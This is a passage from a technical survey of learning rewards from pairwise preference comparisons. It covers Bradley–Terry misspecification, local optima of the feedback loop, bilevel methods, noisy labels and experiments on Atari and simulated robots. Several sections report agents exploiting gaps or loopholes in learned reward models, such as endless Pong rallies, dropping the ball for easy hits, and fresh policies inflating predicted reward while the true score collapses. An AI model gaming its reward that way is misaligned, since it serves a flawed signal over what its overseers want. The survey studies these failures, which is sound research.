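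This proves that learning is possible with one bit per round, but it gives no useful estimate of how long learning takes. The algorithm's running time grows only polynomially with $K$, whereas several earlier algorithms had to search through all possible policies. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (2025) describes one earlier method as computationally infeasible. Pavlovic and colleagues support their algorithm with proofs but report no experiments in the main paper, and they leave open whether a better rate is possible. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) presents a method that also explores by randomization. In experiments, it was competitive with learning from numerical rewards while using few comparisons, though its guarantee assumes that the learner has a reliable solver for ordinary reinforcement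 learning.

### When the Bradley–Terry model is false

All of these guarantees depend on a correct model of the judge. The Bradley–Terry model requires odds to multiply. If a judge prefers clip A to B 75% of the time and B to C 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1 in each case, so the model must predict odds of 9 to 1, or 90%, for A over C. A real judge might prefer A to C only 60% of the time, and then no set of scores can reproduce all three percentages.

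Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that in that case the usual fit converges to the Bradley–Terry model whose predictions are closest to the judge's true probabilities. Closeness here means the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another. The divergence is averaged over all pairs, with more weight on the pairs the judge saw more often, so the result depends on which comparisons the program selected.

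Suppose a judge prefers clip A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 70% of the time. If the program shows all three pairs equally often, the best fit gives the clips equal scores and predicts 50% for every pair. If 80% of the comparisons are between A and B, with 10% for each of the other pairs, the fit ranks A first, C second and B last. It predicts that the judge will choose A over B 66% of the time, close to the true 70%, and A over C 58% of the time, when the true rate is 30%. If the program had mostly shown B and C, B would have ranked first. More answers in the same proportions would only increase the statistical confidence in the same ranking.

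Pukdee and colleagues tested this on 16 artificial items with simulated answers. When the Bradley–Terry model was true, the average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 percentage points with 128 comparisons to 2.8 points with 131,072. When they altered the probabilities so that no scores could fit them, the error fell from 10.2 to 6.6 points. The fitted scores approached the best approximation the model allows, so most of the remaining error came from the model and would persist with any amount of data.

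The theorem also suggests when the Bradley–Terry model may fail. The model holds if the preferred and the rejected item come from two independent sources, but it becomes doubtful if, for example, someone made the preferred answer by editing the rejected one. Control tasks can add another problem, because a judge's choices may fit the model perfectly when each clip has its own score, even though no sum of per-step rewards gives those scores. A judge who prefers a car's narrow escape to its imminent crash may be an example.

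When preferences form a cycle, no policy is best in the usual sense. Wang and colleagues propose looking for a policy, possibly a random mixture, that the judge prefers to any alternative at least half the time. In the example above, this policy chooses A, B or C with equal probability. They give an efficient algorithm for problems that have few states and a judge who compares episodes only by how they end.

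### Why practice stays far above the minimum

A reward network can represent far more reward functions than a list of 1,024 candidates. A network that takes in the walker's 30 numbers and has two hidden layers of 256 units contains about 74,000 weights. PEBBLE nevertheless reached 60% of the true-reward score on the walker with 150 comparisons from a scripted teacher, which carry at most 150 bits. The network probably makes up the rest through its tendency to fit smooth functions, so that an answer about one posture also informs its predictions for similar ones. The linear theorem can't predict how many fewer comparisons this requires. The kernel theorem assumes smoothness, but its rate for 30 inputs is far too pessimistic to be useful.

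Judges also give one answer for a whole segment, which doesn't show which steps mattered. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) studies episodes of $H$ steps divided into $m$ segments, each with its own feedback. With binary feedback, both the upper and the lower bound on regret contain the factor $\exp(Hr_{\max}/2m)$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward for a step. For 1,000 steps and rewards up to 1, this factor is $e^{500}$ if the whole episode is one segment and $e^{25}$, or about 70 billion, if it is divided into 20 segments of 50 steps. Real training needs far fewer answers because the factor describes the worst case, but its growth with segment length is consistent with what the Fisher information shows about large gaps.

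If the judge reports the total reward of each segment as a number, the best achievable regret doesn't depend on $m$. In that setting, the extra regret comes mainly from reducing a large total to a yes or no. But *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that some other problems are fundamentally harder when the learner sees only a trajectory's total reward, even as an exact number, than when it sees the reward for every step.

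The ten-answer argument assumes that the program can ask any question. A learner that has no model of how its body moves can't do this, because it has no clip of walking to show until some policy produces one. Wang and colleagues' theory therefore allows comparisons only between trajectories that the algorithm has generated. They also point out that, without good initial data, collecting the clips for a complete reward model in advance is an exploration problem at least as hard as reinforcement learning.

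The choice of clips can matter as much as their number. In another test on the 16 artificial items, Pukdee and colleagues changed how often the rejected item was very poor or very good. Both extremes left some differences between items poorly measured, and accuracy fell. They found a similar pattern in real data. They trained reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets of written answers, then tested them all on one of the four, using labels from another reward model. Accuracy ranged from 74% to 82%. The two lowest scores came from datasets focused on safety, whose comparisons covered the general-purpose test questions poorly.

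The coverage of a fixed dataset is set when it is collected, but coverage in the training loop changes with the policy. If a walker only crawls, every comparison is between two crawls, and the features of upright walking lie far outside anything the judge has seen. The $\Lambda$ of Zhu and colleagues is then very large, and another thousand comparisons between crawls would do little to reduce it.

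## How can the learner settle on inferior behaviour?

Training can stall in three ways. The reward model may fit the judge's answers badly. The policy may fail to earn the highest total reward possible under a fixed reward model. Or the policy may settle on behaviour that the reward model rates highly, so that nothing prompts a comparison with better behaviour. The first two problems are common throughout machine learning, but the third arises here because the policy produces the clips used to train the reward model.

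### Fitting the reward model

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and write $x_i$ for the difference between the features of the two options in comparison $i$. Zhu and colleagues calculated how the average cross-entropy loss curves as the weights $\theta$ change:

$$\nabla^2 \ell(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n s_i(1-s_i)\,x_i x_i^\top$$

Here $s_i$ is the predicted probability that the judge prefers the first option. No term in the sum can curve downwards, so the loss is convex (equivalently, the Bradley–Terry log-likelihood is concave). Any point where the loss has zero slope therefore fits the answers as well as possible. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) proves that gradient descent reaches the minimum quickly if the true reward has this linear form.

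However, several reward functions can minimise the loss equally well if they differ only in how they score a feature that never varied within a compared pair. For example, if both walkers in every pair are equally tall, the comparisons don't determine how torso height should be scored. Similarly, if the clips fall into two groups and no comparison crosses between them, adding 100 to every score in one group leaves the loss unchanged. For a list of separate items, the answers determine the scores only if chains of comparisons connect all the items.

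Zhu and colleagues constructed a four-option problem in which a perfect fit to the data can select a bad option because the data barely covers the good ones. The options have true rewards of −0.9, −1, 0 and 0.1. Every comparison is between options 1 and 2, except for one between options 2 and 3. A Bradley–Terry judge wrongly prefers option 2 in that single comparison 27% of the time. When this happens in a large dataset, the fit gives a positive weight to a feature that only options 1 and 2 have, which ranks both poor options above both good ones. Another ten thousand comparisons between options 1 and 2 can't correct this weight, because both options have the feature.

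A neural reward model multiplies weights together, so its loss is no longer convex. The simplest example is a reward $r(x) = vwx$ with two weights, $v$ and $w$. Setting both to 1 gives $r(x) = x$, and so does setting both to −1. At the midpoint, both weights are zero and the model predicts 50% for every pair. If $r(x) = x$ fits the comparisons better than that, the loss is higher at the midpoint than at both ends, which is impossible for a convex loss. The slope at the midpoint is also zero, so gradient descent started there would never move.

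Zhu and colleagues extend their error bound to nonlinear rewards, but the extended bound has an extra term that more comparisons don't reduce, and they leave open how to remove it. They also show that, with unlimited comparisons, the true reward minimizes the loss if the network can represent it, though this doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find that reward.

### Improving the policy against a fixed reward model

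A policy can get stuck even with a perfect reward model, as with the walker that shuffles on its knees. A reward model learned from comparisons may make this more likely. *Two-Step Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Actions* (2024) describes an experiment with two reward models trained on the same recorded robot data, one from the true rewards and one from simulated preferences. The researchers trained policies on each model and scored them with that same model. Policies soon scored highly on the model trained from true rewards, but finding a good policy on the model trained from preferences could take much longer, and some runs had not found a decent one after a lot of training.

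Errors in the reward model can't explain those low scores, because the same model did the scoring. The scores may be low because comparisons constrain only the total reward for each clip, so the model can spread that reward over the steps in ways that are hard to learn from. We can recognize this failure if another policy, perhaps from a fresh run, earns a higher total from the same reward model. More comparisons may not help, since the reward model already gives better behaviour a higher score than the policy's current behaviour.

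### The local optimum of the loop

A *local optimum of the loop* is a policy and a reward model that together meet three conditions:

- The policy is the best one according to the reward model.
- The reward model fits the judge's answer to every pair that the policy produces.
- A better policy exists, but its behaviour never appears in a comparison.

Refitting the reward model changes nothing, because it already fits. Further practice changes nothing either, because the policy already earns the highest predicted return.

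In this constructed example with calculated numbers, a delivery robot can take route A, B or C, whose true values to the judge are 2, 3 and 10. The judge has compared only A and B, and has always preferred B. The reward model scores A at −2 and B at +2, and leaves C at its starting score of 0. From the gap of 4 between A and B, the model predicts that the judge will choose B over A 98% of the time, which fits the judge's answers well.

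The policy chooses each route with a probability proportional to $e^{4 \times \text{score}}$. The weights are about 0.0003 for A, 2,981 for B and 1 for C, so the robot takes C with probability 0.00034. Each question shows two independent choices by this policy. The answer can reveal how good C is only if exactly one of the two is C, which has a probability of

$$2 \times 0.00034 \times 0.99966 \approx 0.00067.$$

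Such a question arrives about once in every 1,490. If the program drew the routes evenly, it would arrive once in every 2.25.

B's score could rise to 3 if the program asks about stored clips of A and B, or trains for longer on the old answers. Since the judge always chose B over A, widening the gap between their scores always lowers the loss. The average wait for a useful question about C would then grow to about 81,000 questions, so more feedback of the same kind can make the problem worse.

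With a budget of 1,400 questions, as in the PEBBLE experiments on the walker, 39% of runs would never get a useful question about C at the original scores, and 98% would never get one after B's score rises to 3. The policy's randomness always leaves some chance of C, so "never compared" in practice means not compared before the budget runs out.

The learner can escape the trap if the judge sees C next to B and prefers C. After that one answer, the fit can rank C highest without contradicting any earlier answer, and the policy will switch to C. The table shows how long that comparison takes to come up when we change one part of the example at a time.

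| Change to the example | Chance of choosing C | Average wait for a useful question |
|---|---|---|
| None: scores of −2, 2 and 0 | 0.00034 | 1,490 questions |
| B's score rises to 3 | 0.000006 | 81,000 |
| C's starting score is −2 | 0.0000001 | 4.4 million |
| C's starting score is 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| The policy uses $e^{\text{score}}$ instead of $e^{4 \times \text{score}}$ | 0.12 | 4.8 |
| The program draws routes evenly | 0.33 | 2.25 |

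### What deepens the trap

Whether the learner settles on inferior behaviour depends partly on the first questions. If the robot starts by choosing evenly among its three routes, the chance that none of ten questions compares C with another route is only 0.3%. But most tasks allow far more than three behaviours. If one clip in a thousand shows the good behaviour, about one question in 500 compares it with something else, and a walker that twitches at random may never take three upright steps. The early answers then rank only clumsy behaviours, and the policy concentrates on the best of those.

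A mistaken early answer can do the same damage. The dataset in Zhu and colleagues' problem is fixed. If a learner instead used predicted scores to choose which options to compare, the accident that has a 27% chance of happening would lead it to keep comparing options 1 and 2 and rarely repeat the one comparison that could correct the mistake.

As the policy gets better at earning the predicted reward, the clips in each pair also become more alike. At the original scores, 99.9% of the robot's questions show B twice, and the answers to those questions can't change the ranking. Driss and colleagues report that in preference-based reinforcement learning, policies trained on the current reward model likewise produce increasingly similar pairs, so each answer is less informative. Their experiments used simulated judges, and they call the trapping an empirical observation rather than a formal result.

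Pessimistic guesses about unseen behaviour make it even harder for the learner to escape. Pessimism makes sense with a fixed dataset, because no further answers will arrive to correct an overestimate. In the training loop, however, it makes the policy less likely to try the behaviour that the judge needs to see. If the reward model initially scores C at −2, the wait grows to 4.4 million questions. Even without deliberate pessimism, a network may give C a low score just because it resembles A.

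Neural networks may also give too much weight to early data, an effect called *primacy bias*. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) demonstrated it in reinforcement learning agents, whose networks overfit their early experience. The paper proposes periodically resetting the last few layers while keeping the replay buffer, so that the network relearns from old and new experience together.

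*Mind the Model, Not the Agent* (2023) distinguishes primacy bias from ordinary overfitting, which can also occur with a dataset that never changes. Primacy bias often appears when a learner makes many updates for each new piece of experience. The paper studies learners with a *world model*, a network that predicts how the environment will respond. A reward model's training data also arrive gradually as the policy changes, but neither work measured the bias in a reward model. Driss and colleagues mention it as a possible reason a single policy's behaviour lacks variety, but they didn't test this.

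If reward models have a primacy bias, one answer in favour of C might barely change scores that a thousand earlier answers had shaped. Early answers can dominate even without this bias. After ten equal batches of questions in PEBBLE, the newest batch makes up only a tenth of the reward model's training data.

### What can break the trap

One remedy is optimism, or scoring unfamiliar behaviour near the top of the range consistent with the answers. If C starts level with B, half of the questions compare C with another route. Too much optimism is less useful. With a starting score of 3 for C, the policy would choose C 98% of the time, so most questions would show C twice and only about one in 28 would compare it with another route. Comparing each new clip with a fixed reference clip, as Wang and colleagues' algorithm does, avoids this problem.

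If the learner can request new comparisons, Zhu and colleagues suggest choosing pairs whose feature differences are least well covered by past comparisons. In their linear setting, the learner can calculate this coverage exactly. With a neural reward model, it needs an estimate of the model's uncertainty, and an ensemble doesn't help if all its networks give C the same low score.

A program can apply such a rule only to behaviour that the learner can produce. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, therefore send the learner to states it has rarely visited, and combine this exploration with policy search and *dueling bandits*, methods that find the best of several options by comparing them in pairs. If the judge's preference probabilities depend on hidden rewards, their algorithm will, with high probability, find a policy within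 a chosen distance of the best one. The learner keeps visiting unfamiliar states even if the current reward model gives them low scores.

Randomness in the policy can also help. If the robot chooses each option with probability proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$, it takes C 12% of the time, and about one question in five is useful. But the robot makes only one decision, while the walker must choose an action at every step. If upright walking required ten unusual actions in a row, each with a 10% chance, random choices would produce the sequence on average once in ten billion attempts. Driss and colleagues found that randomness alone gave only moderate variety in a simple navigation task.

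Finally, the learner can escape inferior behaviour by generalizing from features that options share. Suppose the judge likes riverside paths, and routes A, B and C include 2, 3 and 10 kilometres of them. If the reward model scores routes only by this length, a single answer preferring B to A is enough to give C the highest score, even though nobody has compared C with another route.

Generalization helps only if A and B differ in the feature that makes C better. If C is better because it avoids a dangerous crossing that both A and B use, comparing A with B won't reveal that. Generalization can also make the problem worse. If people preferred B because it has fewer stairs than A, and C has more stairs than either, the model will lower its score for C.

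### Reward and policy as a two-level problem

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *PARL*, express the loop as a *bilevel* problem, in which one optimization contains another. The lower level finds the best policy for the current reward model. The upper level adjusts the reward model to predict the judge's answers about that policy's behaviour:

$$\max_{\nu}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau_0,\tau_1 \sim \theta^*(\nu)}\big[\,y\log P_\nu(\tau_0 \succ \tau_1) + (1-y)\log P_\nu(\tau_1 \succ \tau_0)\,\big]$$

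$$\text{where}\quad \theta^*(\nu) = \arg\max_{\theta} V_\nu(\theta)$$

Here $\nu$ denotes the reward model's weights, $\theta$ the policy's weights, and $V_\nu(\theta)$ the return the reward model predicts for the policy. The trajectories $\tau_0$ and $\tau_1$ come from the best policy for that reward model, and $y$ is 1 if the judge prefers $\tau_0$. *Bilevel reinforcement learning via the development of hyper-gradient without lower-level convexity* (2024) formulates RLHF in the same way.

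Chakraborty and colleagues argue that methods such as PEBBLE optimize the wrong objective because they ignore how changing the reward model changes the pairs the judge will see. The gradient of the two-level objective includes the usual term for fitting the reward model to the current pairs, plus a term for how changing the reward model changes the policy and therefore the pairs.

The two-level objective measures how well the reward model predicts answers about its own policy, but doesn't include the policy's true return. At the trapped scores in the route example, almost every question compares B with itself, so no model can do better than predict 50%, and the average log-likelihood is −0.694. With an accurate reward model, almost every question would compare C with itself, and the average would be −0.693. The objective therefore hardly distinguishes the trap from the best policy.

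The exact slope can even point the wrong way. Suppose the judge always prefers C to B. Fitting the present pairs pushes C's score up, with a slope of 0.0006. But a higher score for C would produce more comparisons between C and B, which the model currently predicts wrongly, and this contributes a slope of −0.0038. The total is about −0.0033, so following the exact slope would lower C's score even further. In this example, the exact slope raises C's score only once it is within about 0.4 of B's. The ordinary loop treats the pairs as given, so it would at least raise C's score whenever a useful comparison happened to come up.

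The convergence theorem in *PARL* is compatible with this outcome. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that the average squared slope of the upper objective shrinks in proportion to $1/T$ over $T$ updates. The algorithm therefore approaches a point where small changes to the reward model no longer improve the objective, but the policy there may be far from the best. At the trapped scores, the squared slope is already about 0.00002, so a run could meet a tolerance of 0.0001 without leaving the trap. The theorem also assumes that each reward model has a unique best policy and that the algorithm receives exact slopes, so the $1/T$ rate doesn't measure how many answers a judge would have to give.

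A later paper, *On the Sample Complexity Bounds of Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (Gaur, Singh and colleagues, 2025), gives a bound on the number of samples needed that grows as $1/\epsilon^3$, apart from logarithmic factors. Its algorithm adds a penalty for how far the policy falls short of the best one, an approach also used in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF* (Shen, Yang and Chen, 2024). *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal, 2026) reduces the bound to $1/\epsilon^2$, so halving $\epsilon$ multiplies it by four instead of eight.

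Both results rely on the *Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition*. For a loss $f$ with minimum $f^*$ and some constant $\mu > 0$, it requires

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\nabla f\|^2 \;\ge\; \mu\,(f - f^*).$$

Some analyses assume a condition under which the slope of the loss can be zero only where the loss is as low as possible. Saxena and colleagues apply it to the policy's loss, which rules out a walker getting stuck on its knees under a fixed reward model. Gaur and colleagues apply it to a function that combines the two levels. They point out that bilevel problems whose lower level isn't convex are generally computationally intractable without further assumptions.

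Saxena and colleagues' setting is close to the route example. Their lower level gives the policy a bonus for randomness, so the best policy chooses actions with exponential weights like the robot's. They also assume that every action's probability stays above some fixed positive minimum. This doesn't protect C, because the minimum can be very small. A minimum of 0.0001, for example, would allow the robot's 0.00034.

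Their $\epsilon$ also bounds the squared slope of the upper objective, apart from errors caused by the limits of the policy and value networks. The algorithm updates the reward model on the order of $1/\epsilon$ times, using about $1/\epsilon$ new pairs each time. At $\epsilon = 0.0001$, that is 100 million answers, ignoring constant factors, and the squared slope at the trapped scores is still below $\epsilon$.

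In practice, the two-level method has done better than these guarantees suggest. Chakraborty and colleagues compared their algorithm with PEBBLE on the walker and on two robot-arm tasks, opening a door and pressing a button, with simulated judges and five runs per task. Their algorithm scored almost as well as training on the true reward, and reduced the samples needed to solve a task by up to 63%. That figure appears to count steps in the environment, so it doesn't show whether the method needed fewer comparisons.

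## What has been seen when training stalls, and what else could explain it?

A learner can stop improving at a low score because it is caught in a local optimum of the loop, because it has too few answers or too many wrong ones, or because its training algorithm can't maximise the reward model it already has. Published experiments include many stalled runs, most with scripted teachers, but few of these experiments were designed to separate the causes.

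### Asking every question at the start

Christiano and colleagues deliberately produced one kind of failure by gathering all the comparisons at the beginning of training, then training the policy without collecting more. They used 700 comparisons for each robot task and roughly 5,000 for each Atari game, all answered by a scripted teacher. The resulting reward models captured only part of the true reward, and policies that maximised that part sometimes behaved bizarrely. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

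The early clips probably explain this. An untrained Pong player constantly misses the ball and rarely scores, so the answers clearly show that missing is bad but barely show that scoring is good. A policy that never misses then earns close to the highest reward that a reward model trained on those answers can give.

If the questions had continued, the teacher would have seen clips of those rallies and preferred any clip in which the policy happened to win a point. Refitting to those comparisons would have raised the reward for scoring. With questions throughout training, the same learner scored about 20 in Pong, where the maximum is 21. So the experiment shows that early comparisons can leave a gap in the learned reward and that a policy can settle on behavior that exploits it, but not that the loop has a local optimum. For that, the rallies would have to persist while questions continued,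 for instance because every clip showed the same rally and every comparison was a tie.

Christiano and colleagues took precautions against training getting permanently stuck. On Atari, they fitted the reward model to the first answers for 200 passes before the policy began to train, to reduce the chance that the policy would irreversibly learn bad behaviour from an untrained reward model. They also kept only the latest 3,000 answers, so that new ones would carry enough weight. They don't report how often runs failed without these measures.

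### Atari games that are hard to explore

The clearest cases of no progress come from Ibarz and colleagues. An expert game tester recorded three to nine episodes of each of the nine games they used. In some runs, the policy was first trained to imitate these recordings, which also stayed in its replay buffer. Other runs used only the comparisons.

Without the recordings, comparisons from a scripted teacher produced no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, two games in which points are rare. In Hero, more comparisons didn't raise the score. In Q\*bert, the learner did better with recordings and about 1,100 comparisons than with 6,800 comparisons and no recordings. A fifth of the recordings, typically a single episode, was enough for a significant improvement.

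When points are rare, most pairs of clips contain none, and the scripted teacher labels them ties. The best possible prediction for a tie is 50%, so the loss on a tie can't fall below 0.69. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the loss stayed close to the lowest value the answers allowed, which means the reward models fitted the answers well but had very little to learn from them.

This looks like missing coverage, since the judge had almost no good behaviour to prefer, but it could also be the difficulty of exploring these games. Random play so rarely reaches the first points that even a learner that could see the game's real score would struggle. Ibarz and colleagues chose Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye for this difficulty. The recordings also teach the policy useful moves directly, as well as leading it to behaviour that the judge can then compare. The difference between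 runs with and without recordings therefore can't show how much of the problem lay in the comparisons.

In Montezuma's Revenge, most of the gap between the expert and learners given recordings seems to have little to do with comparisons. The expert averaged 33,220 points. A learner with recordings and the real score reached 4,640, and one with a reward model instead of the real score reached about 3,000.

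In other games, the learner made progress, but doubling the number of answers helped little or not at all. The table lists its scores without recordings beside those of the 2017 learner, which used a different training algorithm.

| Game | Ibarz, 3,400 answers | Ibarz, 6,800 answers | Christiano, 3,300 answers | Christiano, 5,500 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 4,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
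| Breakout | 40 | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Enduro | 1,400 | 1,600 | 0 | 0 |
| Pong | 19 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| Q\*bert | 7,800 | 5,800 | 5,000 | 13,000 |
| Seaquest | 800 | 1,000 | 800 | 1,200 |

The drops in Beamrider and Q\*bert are averages over three runs, so they could be due to chance. Even if they are real, they don't reflect a fixed limit on what a learner can gain from comparisons in these games. The 2017 learner's score in Q\*bert more than doubled with more answers, and Ibarz's learner benefited from more answers in Beamrider once it had the recordings. Pong is different because a score of 19 leaves almost no room for improvement.

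Human judges sometimes made the problem worse. Ibarz and colleagues found that their judges preferred clips in which the policy seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. This preference was expected to encourage exploration, but it created "reward pits", where the policy kept repeating fruitless behaviour. This is closer to the trap in the route example than anything in the scripted runs, and it happened while people were still answering questions. The cause was different, though, because these judges rewarded something other than the game's score, while the judge's answers in the route example are correct but never include the best route.

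### Wrong answers

Ibarz and colleagues point out that when a scripted teacher gives correct answers, a low score means either that the reward model fits badly or that the policy fails to maximise the learned reward. They argue that a good fit should make the learned reward a good substitute for the true one, but this ignores gaps in what the comparisons cover. With human teachers, the score may also be low because they press the wrong key or want something different from what the researchers are measuring.

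The second possibility explains some of the worst results from human feedback. In Montezuma's Revenge, the judges penalised deaths, which the game's score does not, and the policy became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the policy sometimes dropped the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. The judges' answers would count as errors against the game's score, but a more careful judge with the same priorities would give the same ones.

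Ibarz and colleagues reversed a share of the scripted answers to measure the effect of mistakes alone. At the 5% to 10% error rate they had found in people, performance hardly dropped in most games. It dropped significantly in Montezuma's Revenge, probably because so few of that game's comparisons are informative that each informative one matters more.

The robot tasks in B-Pref were more sensitive. The scripted teachers that hurt training there were *Mistake*, which reverses 10% of its answers, and *Stoc*, which answers with Bradley–Terry probabilities. Lee and colleagues tried *label smoothing*, a common remedy that treats every answer as slightly less than certain, but it didn't help. A third teacher, *Equal*, declares a tie when the two clips' total rewards are close. On the quadruped, it was more useful than the perfect teacher, which suggests that forcing a choice between nearly identical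 clips adds little.

Mistake and Stoc make errors on different pairs. Stoc errs more often as the difference in reward between the clips shrinks. If one 50-step clip of the walker earns 0.1 more reward per step than the other, Stoc picks the worse one 0.7% of the time. When the difference is 0.02 per step, the error rate is 27%, and at 0.002 it is 48%. As the policy settles into a single gait, its clips become more alike, and Stoc's answers become nearly random. A person would presumably find those pairs harder too. Choosing the worse of two almost equal clips usually does little harm, because the policy loses hardly any reward by imitating it.

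The Mistake teacher is just as likely to prefer a fall to a smooth stride as it is to confuse two similar strides, and the first error distorts the reward model far more. If the model already puts a gap of 5 between the stride and the fall, the formula for the slope of the loss implies that one wrong answer narrows the gap about 150 times as strongly as one right answer widens it. With 10% of answers wrong, the two effects cancel at a gap of $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$, whatever the true difference is.

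The usual adjustment for careless answers covers only part of this. Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers are random. Half of random answers are right by chance, so this allows for only 5% wrong answers, which is the lower end of the human error rate in Atari and half that of the Mistake teacher.

### People compared with scripts

If wrong answers were the main reason training stalls, reward models trained on ordinary people's answers should do clearly worse than those trained on error-free scripted answers. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) compared the two on a large scale in *Uni-RLHF*. They paid about 100 people, none with experience in reinforcement learning or robotics, to compare clips from existing datasets. They fitted reward models to either these answers or scripted ones, and used them to train policies on the same fixed datasets.

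Human and scripted answers gave similar results on nine locomotion datasets. With one training algorithm and a standard network as the reward model, the average score was 73.3 with human answers and 73.7 with scripted ones, on a scale where 100 is expert level. Human answers did slightly worse on maze and robot-hand tasks. They did better in a simulated left turn across traffic, where the success rate was 70%, compared with 52% for scripted answers.

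In Yuan and colleagues' tests on five Atari games, human answers did much better in Breakout (33.5 against 3.0) and considerably better in Q\*bert, but in Boxing, Enduro and Pong the difference was smaller than the standard deviation across the three runs. Their claim that human answers consistently did better is therefore overstated.

These crowd workers were also better prepared than most. They saw five examples with expert explanations, and the researchers discarded work that fell below an accuracy threshold on pairs that experts had already judged. In a trial on the left-turn task, each of these steps raised accuracy, and agreement with the experts reached 98%. The study shows that people can replace scripts when their answers are carefully screened, but it provides little evidence about unscreened answers. It also didn't test whether human errors trap a policy in the loop, because the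 policies never produced new clips for anyone to judge.

### Filtering suspect answers

A learning algorithm can also look for the errors itself. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) relies on the tendency of neural networks to learn general patterns before they memorise individual errors. An answer is therefore suspect if the reward model assigns it a very low probability.

Their threshold follows from a short calculation. Suppose the loss on every trusted answer is at most $\rho = 0.3$. The model then gives each of those answers a probability of at least $e^{-0.3} \approx 0.74$. If someone had reversed one of them, its probability would be at most 0.26 and its loss at least 1.35. For small $\rho$, this limit is approximately

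$$-\ln\rho + \frac{\rho}{2}.$$

RIME leaves out answers whose loss exceeds a threshold of this form. If the loss exceeds a second, higher threshold, RIME reverses the answer and trains on it. Correct answers about new behaviour can have a high loss too, so the first threshold also includes an allowance that grows with the spread of the losses and shrinks as training goes on.

That allowance matters a lot when a learner is trapped. In the route example, the reward model scores B at 2 and C at 0, so it gives C only a 12% chance of beating B. When the judge finally compares the two and prefers C, the loss is 2.13. With a threshold of 1.35 and no allowance, the filter would discard the one answer that could get the robot out of the trap. Cheng and colleagues didn't test this case, but any filter that discards answers for being surprising runs the same risk.

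Cheng and colleagues report that RIME did significantly better than earlier methods on walking and robot-arm tasks when a scripted teacher reversed some of its answers. They also noticed that performance can drop sharply when a PEBBLE learner switches from unguided exploration to training on the learned reward. At the switch, PEBBLE keeps the exploring policy but resets the network that estimates future returns, and a reward model fitted to faulty answers then guides the policy poorly. RIME first trains the reward model to predict the exploration reward, so that it can keep the policy, the return estimator and the reward model. With 30% of the answers wrong, this made the drop smaller and the recovery faster on the walker and the quadruped. Someone who looked at the score just after the switch could easily mistake the drop for a lasting stall.

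### Training a fresh policy on the finished reward model

A successful policy doesn't prove that its reward model is sound. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* by freezing finished reward models and training new, randomly initialised policies on them, which they call *relearning*. The preference comparisons came from a simulated judge whose errors followed the Bradley–Terry model.

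In their main experiment, a two-legged cheetah learned to run using 2,000 comparisons. The researchers trained the original policy for between one million and eight million steps, with the number of comparisons fixed. For each training length, they ran the whole procedure ten times and trained five fresh policies on each finished reward model. Training the original policy for longer improved its performance but made the fresh policies perform worse.

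McKinney and colleagues suggest that the comparisons had become too one-sided. A policy that trains for longer between rounds of questions improves more, so a larger share of the 2,000 comparisons shows fast running. The reward model then has little data on how the cheetah gets from flailing to running, a stage every new policy has to go through. The original policy had already passed that stage, so the final reward model's scores for flailing no longer affected it.

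In a second experiment, the learner moved around a grid of two rooms joined by a narrow doorway, and the true reward favoured staying in one of them. The original policies rarely visited the other room, so the comparisons gave little information about the reward there, and a single reward model sometimes gave squares in that room a very high score by accident. Some fresh policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When the researchers averaged five reward models, every fresh policy did at least as well as its original. In a simpler grid with only one goal, longer training didn't harm the fresh policies.

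Ibarz and colleagues had run a similar test on Atari, training new policies against a frozen reward model. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new policies did far worse than the originals. They found loopholes in the reward model, so the predicted reward rose while the game score collapsed. During normal training, the judge could see such behaviour and mark it down. The researchers found lasting exploitation only when they froze the reward model.

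A fresh policy did not do significantly better than the original in any game, and Ibarz and colleagues conclude that training the policy and the reward model together isn't a problem in itself. But this test would probably miss a local optimum of the loop. In the route example, a fresh robot trained on the finished scores of −2, 2 and 0 would also choose B, because the reward model can't direct a new policy to behaviour whose value it never learned. Relearning mainly tests whether the model is reliable away from the original policy's recent behaviour, and a model can fail that test even when the original policy was excellent.

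### Telling the causes apart

Several checks could narrow down why a particular run has stalled. Researchers have used some of them, but mostly on other kinds of runs, so it is partly an inference that they would help with a stalled one.

| Check | Telling result | Likely cause | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the same algorithm on the true reward | It stalls too | Weak policy optimisation or exploration | Studies, including Christiano and colleagues and Ibarz and colleagues |
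| Train a fresh policy on the current reward model | Predicted and true returns both rise | The first policy was stuck | McKinney and colleagues tested finished models; using it on a stalled run is an inference |
| Correct the stored answers and refit | The policy recovers | Wrong answers | Inference; Ibarz and colleagues varied the error rate in separate runs |
| Compare a known better behaviour with the current one | A few answers are enough for the policy to improve | Missing coverage | Inference; Ibarz and colleagues tried something close to it |
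| Continue with the same kind of questions | The score rises steadily | Too few answers | Inference; studies compare separate runs with different budgets |

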